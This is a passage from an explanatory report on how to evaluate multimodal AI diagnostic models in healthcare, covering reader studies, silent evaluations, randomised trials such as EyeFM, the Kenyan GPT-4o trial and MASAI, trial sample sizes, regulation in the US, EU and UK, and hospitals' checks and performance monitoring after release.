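A good case for net benefit therefore needs to show, along with a higher average accuracy, how many correct answers clinicians abandoned because of bad advice, how serious those cases were, and how accurate the model is at the hospital that will use it. Design can improve the balance of benefit and harm, for example by warning clinicians when the inputs conflict or a key result is missing. But the hospital has to test the exact display it will use, since the radiologists in Spitzer's study reacted very differently to three versions of advice from the same model.

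### What reader studies cannot show

Participants in a reader study usually review one case at a time, with no other work to do. In an emergency department, a doctor treating a woman with chest pain might have a dozen patients and read the model's output between interruptions. A tired doctor could rely on the model more, or could ignore its output as one more alert.

Reader studies also use an artificial mix of cases, with many patients who have the disease, because researchers need them to measure sensitivity. In emergency departments, about 1 in 980 patients with chest pain has an aortic dissection, so a doctor could see hundreds of correct "no dissection" results before the first wrong one. A study with 20 or 50 cases cannot reproduce the trust that such a run would create.

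Mistakes in these studies have no consequences either. A participant can add an unlikely disease to a list of three without exposing anyone to a CT scan, or choose a harmless diagnosis without sending a sick patient home. In real care, the same doctor might be more cautious, order more tests or ask a colleague.

Reader studies also assess only the diagnosis or the plan. O'Sullivan and colleagues found fewer errors in assisted assessments, but these were of past patients and did not affect their treatment. Finding out whether patients do better requires trials in which doctors act on the model's advice, such as the EyeFM trial in eye care and a study in Kenyan primary care clinics.

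## Prospective studies and randomised trials with patients

To show that a model benefits patients, researchers have to enrol patients as they arrive (a prospective study) and eventually let the model influence their care. Few researchers have done this with multimodal models, and none of the studies in Feng's audit did.

A careful hospital would take three steps, giving the model more influence over care at each:

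| Step | Who sees the output | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent evaluation | Researchers only | Share of patients with an output in time, correct diagnoses, missed disease, and whether the model or the doctor got there first |
| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians, with a senior colleague checking | How often they open and follow the advice, time added, extra tests, harmful advice |
| Randomised trial | Clinicians in one of two groups | Correct diagnosis, time to diagnosis, tests per patient, missed disease and patients' health, in both groups |

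### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the model runs on data from current patients, but staff cannot see its output. In an emergency department, for example, the software would collect the triage notes, ECG, X-ray and first troponin of every patient with chest pain and store a time-stamped estimate. A month or so later, researchers would compare the stored estimates with the patients' final diagnoses.

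The time stamps matter as much as the diagnoses. A correct alarm at 14:20 doesn't help if the doctor already ordered the CT scan at 14:05. Researchers should also count the patients for whom the model produced no output. If it finds 90% of dissections when it has all its inputs, but the inputs arrive in time for only 70% of patients, it finds about 63% in practice.

This step is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the model's own predictions start to influence outcomes.

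The reference standard is difficult to establish. Doctors scan only the patients they are worried about, so if the model flags someone they sent home, there is no scan to check it against. These patients show whether the model adds anything, so researchers have to phone them and search other hospitals' records to find out what happened. The hospital must also decide beforehand what to do when the hidden output suggests a dissection in someone who is about to leave. One reasonable rule is that a doctor outside the treating team reviews the most urgent alarms immediately and steps in if she agrees.

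ScreenTrustCAD, a mammography study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, avoided that problem by hiding the AI's result only from the two radiologists who read each mammogram. If the AI's score was above a fixed level, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than conventional reading. Because every woman received all three readings, the researchers could compare the methods on the same people. But this design cannot show whether the AI improves women's long-term outcomes, because no separate group went without it.

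### A chest clinic in Turkey

*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues, 2026) is close to a silent evaluation of general-purpose models with both text and images. The study enrolled 120 consecutive adults with respiratory complaints at a university hospital in Giresun between October and December 2025. For each patient, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot received the chest X-ray and a standard form with symptoms, history and examination findings, and each had to give one diagnosis.

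Three pulmonologists saw the same form and X-ray, and the reference diagnosis was whatever at least two of them agreed on:

| | Agreement with the reference diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Pulmonologist who examined the patient | 90.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 65.0% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.3% |

The models did better than a program that always answered "asthma", which would have scored 36%, but far worse than the specialist. With 120 patients, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's score is about 56% to 73%.

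The average also doesn't show the most serious errors. The reference panel diagnosed lung cancer in three patients. ChatGPT and Copilot missed all three, and Gemini recognised at most one (the paper's tables are inconsistent). ChatGPT identified all four cases of pneumonia, but it also diagnosed pneumonia in seven patients who, according to the panel, did not have it. Three cancers are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a hospital that found the same errors in its own silent evaluation should not go on to a pilot.

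The reference standard is weak because it came from doctors who had the same information as the models. A better design would have waited some months and established the diagnoses from CT scans, biopsies and the course of the illness. The form was also tidier than a hospital record, because it included answers that the clinic does not routinely document. Bektaş Aksoy and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes, workflow or safety, and they conclude that the models are not ready to replace expert judgement.

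### Supervised pilots and the Tsinghua eye clinic

In a supervised pilot, a few clinicians see the model's output while treating patients, and someone checks how they use it. The aim is to learn whether the model fits into the working day and whether its advice causes harm, and to fix the software before it is locked for a large trial. Pilots are too small to show that patients do better. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* recommends DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this early stage.

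The use of AI at an eye clinic in Beijing shows why studies with patients are necessary. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) reports that Tsinghua Changgung Hospital has used a system called AI-TEC since November 2025. Its five kinds of AI agent collect the patient's history before the visit, prioritise patients and schedule examinations, support diagnosis, support treatment decisions and handle follow-up. Ophthalmologists remain responsible for the patients.

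*China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026) summarises the first results, which Yan and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. The system was at first poor at recognising disease in eye scans. Its developers had trained it on almost 27,000 images of mixed quality with incomplete labels. After ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 good-quality images with correct labels, its AUROC rose above 0.93.

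About five months after the start, the staff still used AI-TEC in only 41 of 1,113 examinations in one month (fewer than 4%). The team then reduced the clicks and manual typing required, and the following month the staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). The simpler interface is the obvious explanation for the rise, but a comparison of two months can't prove it.

Low use would make it much harder for a randomised trial to detect a model's benefit. Suppose a model raises the share of correct diagnoses by 17 percentage points whenever a doctor consults it. If doctors consult it for 23% of patients, the average gain across all patients is about 4 points, and at 4% it is less than one point. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share for whom doctors use the model, so a trial at 23% use needs roughly 19 times as many patients as one in which doctors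 use it for every patient.

The Tsinghua results cover accuracy and use but not whether patients kept more of their sight. Yan and colleagues themselves write that the success of such a system should depend on better workflow and health outcomes rather than "superior benchmark performance".

### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the model, so that, apart from the model, the two groups differ only by chance. Researchers can randomise individual patients, the clinicians who treat them, or whole clinics.

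Randomising individual patients gives the most information for a given number of people. It works well when the model is used outside the consultation, as with software that sorts mammograms after the women have gone home, but badly when the model advises the doctor during the visit. A doctor who sees advice about one patient's back pain will remember it when treating the next patient in the comparison group. This contamination makes the groups more alike and the model look less useful than it is.

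Randomising clinicians avoids most of that, but the trial needs more patients because those treated by the same clinician tend to have similar results. As with answers from the same reader, the number needed is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients each clinician treats and *ρ* is the correlation between their results.

Randomising clinics is the right choice when a model changes how a whole department works, for example by reordering the queue. But clinics differ a great deal, and a trial rarely includes many. One solution is the stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the model and the clinics switch to it one after another in random order. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions such a trial in acute stroke care at only four centres. The analysis of a stepped-wedge trial has to separate the effect of the model from the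 effects of anything else that changed over the same months.

### The EyeFM trial

The strongest result for a multimodal diagnostic model comes from an eye-screening trial in China. EyeFM is a vision-language model that its developers pretrained on 14.5 million eye images of five types, together with clinical text. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*, randomised 668 people at high risk of retinal disease to 16 ophthalmologists, half of whom worked with EyeFM and half without it:

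| | With EyeFM | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Patients who followed advice on looking after themselves | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed advice to see a specialist | 33.7% | 20.2% |

The double-masked trial compared ophthalmologists using EyeFM with ophthalmologists working as usual, a strong comparator for screening. Experts determined the correct diagnosis. Participants were equally satisfied in both groups. According to AlphaGalileo's *Ophthalmic Foundation Models*, the ophthalmologists with EyeFM wrote their reports about a minute faster.

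The main statistical weakness is that each group had only eight doctors, so a few unusually good or poor ones could shift the result considerably. Each ophthalmologist saw about 42 people. If the patients were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 16.8-point gain in correct diagnoses would be about 11 to 22 points. If results for the same doctor's patients had a correlation of 0.10, which the kidney trial's planners assumed for answers from the same participant, the variance would be about five times as large and the interval would be roughly 3 to 30 points. With that correlation, the gain in correct referrals could be due to chance. EyeFM very probably helped these doctors to diagnose, but a hospital should not rely on a 17-point gain.

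Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, point out other limits of the trial. It took place at a single screening centre, with mostly middle-aged participants (79.5% of them men), and covered common retinal diseases. The researchers followed patients long enough to see whether they took the advice, but not long enough to see whether they lost less sight. Even with EyeFM, only a third of those advised to see a specialist did so.

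Ashraf and colleagues also read the study as evidence that combining several kinds of images with text works better than images alone. The randomised trial cannot establish this, because it compared EyeFM with no AI. An image-only model might have helped the ophthalmologists just as much, and a trial would need a third group using such a model to find out.

The same paper includes a separate reader study, in which 44 ophthalmologists from six countries diagnosed images with and without EyeFM. A university news article, Trinoskey's *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*, describes the trial as if these 44 had taken part in it. It also quotes Sayoko Moroi, a co-author of the EyeFM paper, cautioning that AI screening does not replace measuring eye pressure or other in-person tests.

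Retinal screening suits AI unusually well because most of the evidence is in the image, the diseases are common in the people screened, and a false alarm usually means one more appointment. The woman with chest pain is a much harder case because the evidence is scattered across notes and tests that arrive at different times, the dangerous disease is rare, and a false alarm means a CT scan with contrast dye. EyeFM's success shows that a multimodal model can help specialists in routine screening, but it is weak evidence that one would help in emergency medicine.

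### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these trials to test a language model gave it only text, so it did not test multimodal diagnosis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where these officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. For 52 of them, GPT-4o read the notes as they typed and responded with a green, yellow or red signal and advice on diagnosis and treatment. The other 51 used the same record system without GPT-4o.

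The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. Of the 9,691 patients enrolled, 9,347 were in the main analysis:

| | With GPT-4o | Without |
|---|---|---|
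| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

In these raw counts, failure was slightly more common with the AI (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment for the clinic and the individual officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI.

The two results can point in opposite directions if the groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. In this invented example, the AI cuts failures by a fifth in both clinics:

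| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The AI looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients attended clinic B, where failure is common for everyone.

The Kenyan patients were spread just as unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Randomisation kept the number of officers in each group almost equal, but not the number of patients at each clinic. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients within the same clinics. It is still compatible with no effect, and the result deserves less trust because it changed direction after adjustment.

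Two smaller problems add to the doubt. Researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which matters because there were fewer than 200 failures in total. They also left out 254 consultations in which it was unclear whether the patient's officer had the AI.

Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the AI's responses safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases and ignored it in 232. The reviewers thought the officers' decision to follow or not follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases, so improving how officers responded to the alerts might have made more difference than improving the model.

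The officers with the AI also kept better notes. In a review of 2,000 consultations, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. But the software let them copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of that improvement may come from the model's text rather than the officers' judgement.

### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with a bad outcome in the two groups, each group then needs about:

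patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A trial needs about 2,300 patients per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.0%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which would still prevent a quarter of the failures, takes about 10,800 per group, almost five times as many.

These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. The planners of the Kenyan trial expected about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which raises the required sample from 10,800 to about 16,200 patients per group, or 360 officers across both groups.

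Enrolling more patients with the same officers would not solve the problem. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of about 0.0056. At that correlation, 50 officers per group would always provide less information than about 8,900 independent patients, however many people they treat. A trial would have to recruit more clinicians to detect the smaller effect.

Rarer outcomes need still larger trials. Only 31 of the Kenyan patients were admitted to hospital or died, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. In the example of the woman with chest pain, suppose doctors miss a quarter of aortic dissections and a model halves the misses. Since about 1 in 980 patients with chest pain has a dissection, a trial would need around 185,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

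Researchers therefore often use a more frequent outcome, such as time to the correct diagnosis, or count several kinds of serious missed diagnosis as a single outcome. Using frequent outcomes makes the trial feasible, but they may be a poor guide to what patients care about. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 people in which software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people developed cancer.

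### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of stronger evidence, although its software reads only mammograms and isn't multimodal. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Researchers at Lund University randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 either to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations with high scores, and one read the others.

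In an early analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

Finding more cancers isn't enough, because software can also miss some that two radiologists would have caught. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which women discover between a normal screening result and the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

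| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, a margin they fixed in advance. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% higher rate, so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

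In the trial, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have shown up within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of benefit, but slow-growing, harmless tumours also have these features. None of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

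Even so, MASAI has three features that the evidence for multimodal models lacks. It enrolled patients from an ordinary screening programme, used the normal standard of care as the comparator, and measured the harm that patients would suffer if the AI failed.

### Whether every model needs a randomised trial

One argument for always requiring a trial is that accuracy poorly predicts what happens in a clinic. In the Kenyan network, an earlier study of 40,000 consultations had linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, yet the trial showed no clear reduction in treatment failure. AI can also do worse than doctors in prospective comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* describes a randomised study with 350 participants in which CC-Cruiser, a system for diagnosing cataracts, was about three times as fast as senior consultants but significantly less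 accurate, with 87.4% of its diagnoses correct.

Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces a model is an unreliable substitute for a randomised trial because other things change too, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. Hospitals often buy software while making other improvements.

The objections to requiring trials are mostly about time and money. The final MASAI results came out almost five years after the first woman joined, and by then there were newer versions of the software it tested, Transpara 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of stored mammograms, version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It would make little sense to repeat a trial of 106,000 women for each update. GPT-4o was also old by the time the Kenyan results appeared. A strict requirement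 for trials would leave hospitals choosing between outdated models with evidence and current models without any.

Studies without randomisation can also reach the right answer. Two in mammography found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI support, but we know they were right about the direction only because MASAI, a randomised trial, found 29% more.

Evidence that a test is accurate can sometimes replace a trial, because if doctors already know that treating a disease works, a test that finds the same disease accurately should benefit patients. In a prospective study of 900 people with diabetes, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. In Thailand, a similar system tested on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites reached a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity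 of 95.4%, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*.

A diagnosis does little good if the patient never reaches treatment. A trial can measure how many patients get there, without waiting years for people to lose their sight. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment completed one, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere as usual. When patients in Rwanda received the AI-supported result immediately, attendance at the specialist rose from 39.6% to 51.5%. These gains came from speed and convenience, so accuracy studies could not have predicted them.

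Evidence of a model's accuracy can't be combined with existing treatment trials to show that patients benefit if the model finds milder disease than those trials covered, or if it changes which patients doctors test. When a trial has already tested the software, it is reasonable to evaluate a new version by comparing it with the old one on the same stored cases, provided both do the same job. A model that takes over part of a doctor's work, or determines who gets a scan, needs its own trial.

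An evaluation of a chest-pain model could combine the two kinds of evidence. The earlier claim was that doctors using the model would miss fewer dissections without ordering more scans. Missed dissections are too rare for any affordable trial to count enough of them, so that part of the claim has to rest on stored records from many hospitals, a silent evaluation and reader studies. Scans are common enough for a trial to count directly. If doctors scan 10% of patients with chest pain, a trial could detect a rise to 12% with about 3,800 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. The trial could also measure how quickly patients with other serious causes, such as a heart attack or a clot in the lung, received the right diagnosis.

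## Regulatory approval, local checks and monitoring after release

Few hospitals will run a trial before they buy a model, and regulators seldom require one. Regulators assess whether a product is safe and effective enough for its intended use, which the manufacturer defines by stating who the patients are, who will use the software and what decision it informs.

Approval covers only the software's stated intended use. If that use is to move suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the manufacturer only has to show that the software does that. A doctor who sends a patient home because the software didn't flag the scan is relying on a claim that no regulator has reviewed. Approval also doesn't establish that the model is accurate at a particular hospital, or that patients do better with it. It usually means that someone outside the company has examined the evidence and that the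 company must report serious incidents.

### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the eye-screening software tested on 900 people with diabetes took this route. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the riskiest devices. Because a 510(k) clearance can rest on a test with stored scans and similarity to an older product, a buyer should ask which route the product took and read the FDA's summary of the evidence.

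The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers a product's whole life cycle. It encourages manufacturers to explain the software's limitations in the labelling, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that developers must train algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, according to MedTech Dive.

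Retraining changes the product, and a significant change normally needs a new application. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make changes it described in advance without one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final guidance of August 2025, under which the plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. For example, a supplier might plan to retrain a chest X-ray model on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%. Extending the model to a new disease would generally need a new application. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service) describes the guidance as nonbinding and notes that an approved device must remain safe and effective after the change.

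Generative AI, including vision-language models, does not have its own rules yet. The main document is FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that the agency describes as neither guidance nor policy. It suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output. It also proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on doctors' training. The assessment would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, 2026).

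Comments on the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices closed on 19 October. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later. Until formal policy is issued, manufacturers of generative products must meet the ordinary requirements for safety and effectiveness.

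### European Union

A diagnostic model needs a CE mark under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis is in class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model for ruling out aortic dissection seems to belong in class III. For all three classes, the manufacturer's clinical evaluation is checked by a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer must then collect data on the product in use and report serious incidents.

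The AI Act adds duties for devices that need such a check, including representative training data, automatic logs and human oversight. Hospitals will have to monitor these systems and to keep the logs for at least six months. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance, at the original assessment, do not require a new assessment. Under the 2024 text, the duties start on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed simplifying the device rules. A hospital that signs a contract for several years should assume that the AI duties will begin before it ends.

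### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, manufacturers register devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Since June 2025 they have had stricter duties to track safety after release. But a lot of software is still in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

A commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission recommends staged authorisations, under which hospitals would use new models under close supervision before the MHRA grants fuller authorisation. It also recommends continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and a public way to look up safety problems with a particular device.

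On 6 October the UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations (UK government, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). This does not put them into force, so the older rules still apply. The same day, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for working out regulatory problems (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). This phase is about monitoring after release.

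### What regulators have authorised

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative one, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026. Hospitals can already buy image-only products and some models that combine kinds of structured data, but the vision-language models that draft diagnoses or reports have not got that far:

| Product | Input | Purpose | FDA status |
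|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Laboratory values, vital signs, age | Estimates the risk of sepsis | Authorised, 2024 |
| a2z-Unified-Triage | Abdominal CT | Flags seven urgent findings | Cleared, 2025 |
| Cognita CXR | Chest X-ray | Assesses the image and drafts a report | Breakthrough designation |
| Aidoc First Read | Chest X-ray | Drafts report text | Breakthrough designation |
| Modella AI's tool | Tissue images and clinical data | Analyses both together | Breakthrough designation |

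Sepsis ImmunoScore is multimodal in the broad sense, although it does not use images. Its developers tested it on patients from hospitals outside the training data and reported an AUROC of 0.81. That is respectable external validation, but it does not show that using the tool reduces deaths from sepsis.

Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025) describes software that moves suspected emergencies up the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan, so if the software misses a finding, the reading is delayed but still happens.

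A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and a faster review because its product could be an important improvement, but it does not authorise the product. As evidence for Cognita, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% gain in reading efficiency from preliminary data, which is a measure of speed. First Read shares its underlying architecture with an FDA-cleared Aidoc CT tool, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. That clearance does not cover writing X-ray reports, a different task on different images.

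One announcement is hard to reconcile with the FDA's statement. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc, which makes software for following up patients between visits, said in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its product. The company called it the first such device in which patients interact directly with a language model. The FDA may not count the functions it cleared as generative, but neither statement makes this clear. UpDoc's product is for care between visits, so its clearance would not change the situation for diagnostic devices.

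### Models that no regulator has reviewed

The woman's doctor could paste her notes and X-ray into an ordinary chatbot and receive a list of diagnoses within a minute. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive, because regulators act mainly on the purpose a company claims for its product. The EU has applied rules to suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but these cover matters such as documentation and copyright and include no test of diagnostic accuracy. Handler adds that doctors often bypass the hospital's IT department to use such tools, so the hospital may not know how many of its diagnoses a chatbot has influenced.

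US law excludes some decision support software for clinicians from the definition of a device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A product that suggests diagnoses from a patient's typed notes might therefore need no FDA review, but it would need one if it also interpreted the patient's X-ray.

The FDA relaxed its approach to decision support in January 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the change as support for earlier deployment, and Handler notes that it shifts more responsibility to developers and health systems. The exemption depends on doctors being able to check the software's reasoning, but the studies of explanations and citations in earlier sections give reason to doubt that they can do so reliably.

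A ban on chatbots is difficult to enforce because doctors can use them on their own phones. A hospital will probably learn more by offering one tool it has tested, logging its use, and asking staff what else they use.

### Before switching a model on

A hospital needs a few weeks of checks even for an approved product:

1. Compare the intended use with the hospital's plan. The patients, the staff and the moment of the decision should all match.
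2. Trace the inputs. Someone should take 300 consecutive patients and compare what reached the model with what is in the record, including units, time stamps and blanks. Laboratories often report very low values as "<5", which software can misread as missing or as zero. If the 300 records contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number checked.
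3. Run the missing-image, wrong-patient and missing-value tests from earlier sections through the installed software.
4. Run the model silently on current patients and add stored cases of rare diseases. If the true sensitivity is 90%, a hospital needs about 107 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 80%.
5. Write the stop rules before anyone sees the results, because it is harder to switch off a tool that staff have come to like.
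6. Name a clinician who answers for the model's use, an engineer who answers for the data feeds, and somebody on every shift who may switch the model off without asking permission.

The stop rules might look like this, with limits that each hospital has to set for itself:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Output appears in the wrong patient's record | Switch off immediately |
| More than 5% of patients in a day have no output | Switch off until the engineer finds the cause |
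| New scanner software, laboratory test or model version | Hide the output until stored cases pass again |
| A patient goes home with a dissection after a reassuring output | Review the case within a day |
| Misses exceed the limit set in advance | Switch off and investigate |

The contract should set out the vendor's duties. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

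### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% after release. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of confirmed cases needed is:

cases = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

With 86 cases, a model that still has 90% sensitivity should miss about nine, so 15 or more misses would be a sensible alarm. How long it takes to collect the cases depends on how common the disease is. In a department that sees 10,000 people with chest pain a year:

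| Condition | Patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Affects 8% of patients | 1,075 | 6 weeks |
| Affects 2% of patients | 4,300 | 5 months |
| Aortic dissection, 1 in 980 | about 84,000 | more than 8 years |

While the hospital collects those 86 cases, the faulty model misses about nine more ill patients than it would have before. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes 316 cases, which requires 15,800 patients if 2% of patients have the disease.

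Checking a model more often makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests twelve separate batches of cases, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one. A monitoring plan should therefore fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each check before raising an alarm.

Hospitals can detect some faults much sooner by tracking measures that don't require confirmed diagnoses. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 11.6% of patients. If a new X-ray machine lowers specificity to 85%, the model flags 16.5%, a change the hospital can detect with about 370 patients, or two weeks of data. Daily counts of missing inputs and average laboratory values can reveal faults just as quickly. But a steady share of flagged patients is not evidence that the model still detects the disease, because a fall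 in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers that share only from 11.6% to 11.4%, too little to notice.

### True diagnoses that arrive late or never

Those calculations assume that the hospital learns every patient's true diagnosis, but in practice it learns mostly about the patients it investigates. Suppose 100 patients have a dissection and the model flags 80 of them, all of whom get a scan. Doctors find five of the other 20 on their own, and 15 go home undiagnosed. The hospital's records then contain 85 dissections, of which the model found 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is 80%.

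Phoning a random tenth of the patients the model cleared finds too few of the missed cases. Among 4,300 patients, 2% of whom have the disease, a model with 80% sensitivity misses about 17, and a one-in-ten sample would contain fewer than two of them on average. Linking all the cleared patients to regional admission and death records is far better, where the law allows it. The results still arrive weeks or months late, so the latest sensitivity figure always describes an earlier period.

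A model can perform worse without any fault in its software when the hospital replaces a scanner, the laboratory adopts a new troponin test, or a nearby clinic closes and sends its patients over. These changes can reduce performance in the same ways as moving the model to another hospital. Staff who plan such changes often don't know that a model could be affected, so the engineer named in step 6 has to be on their notification list.

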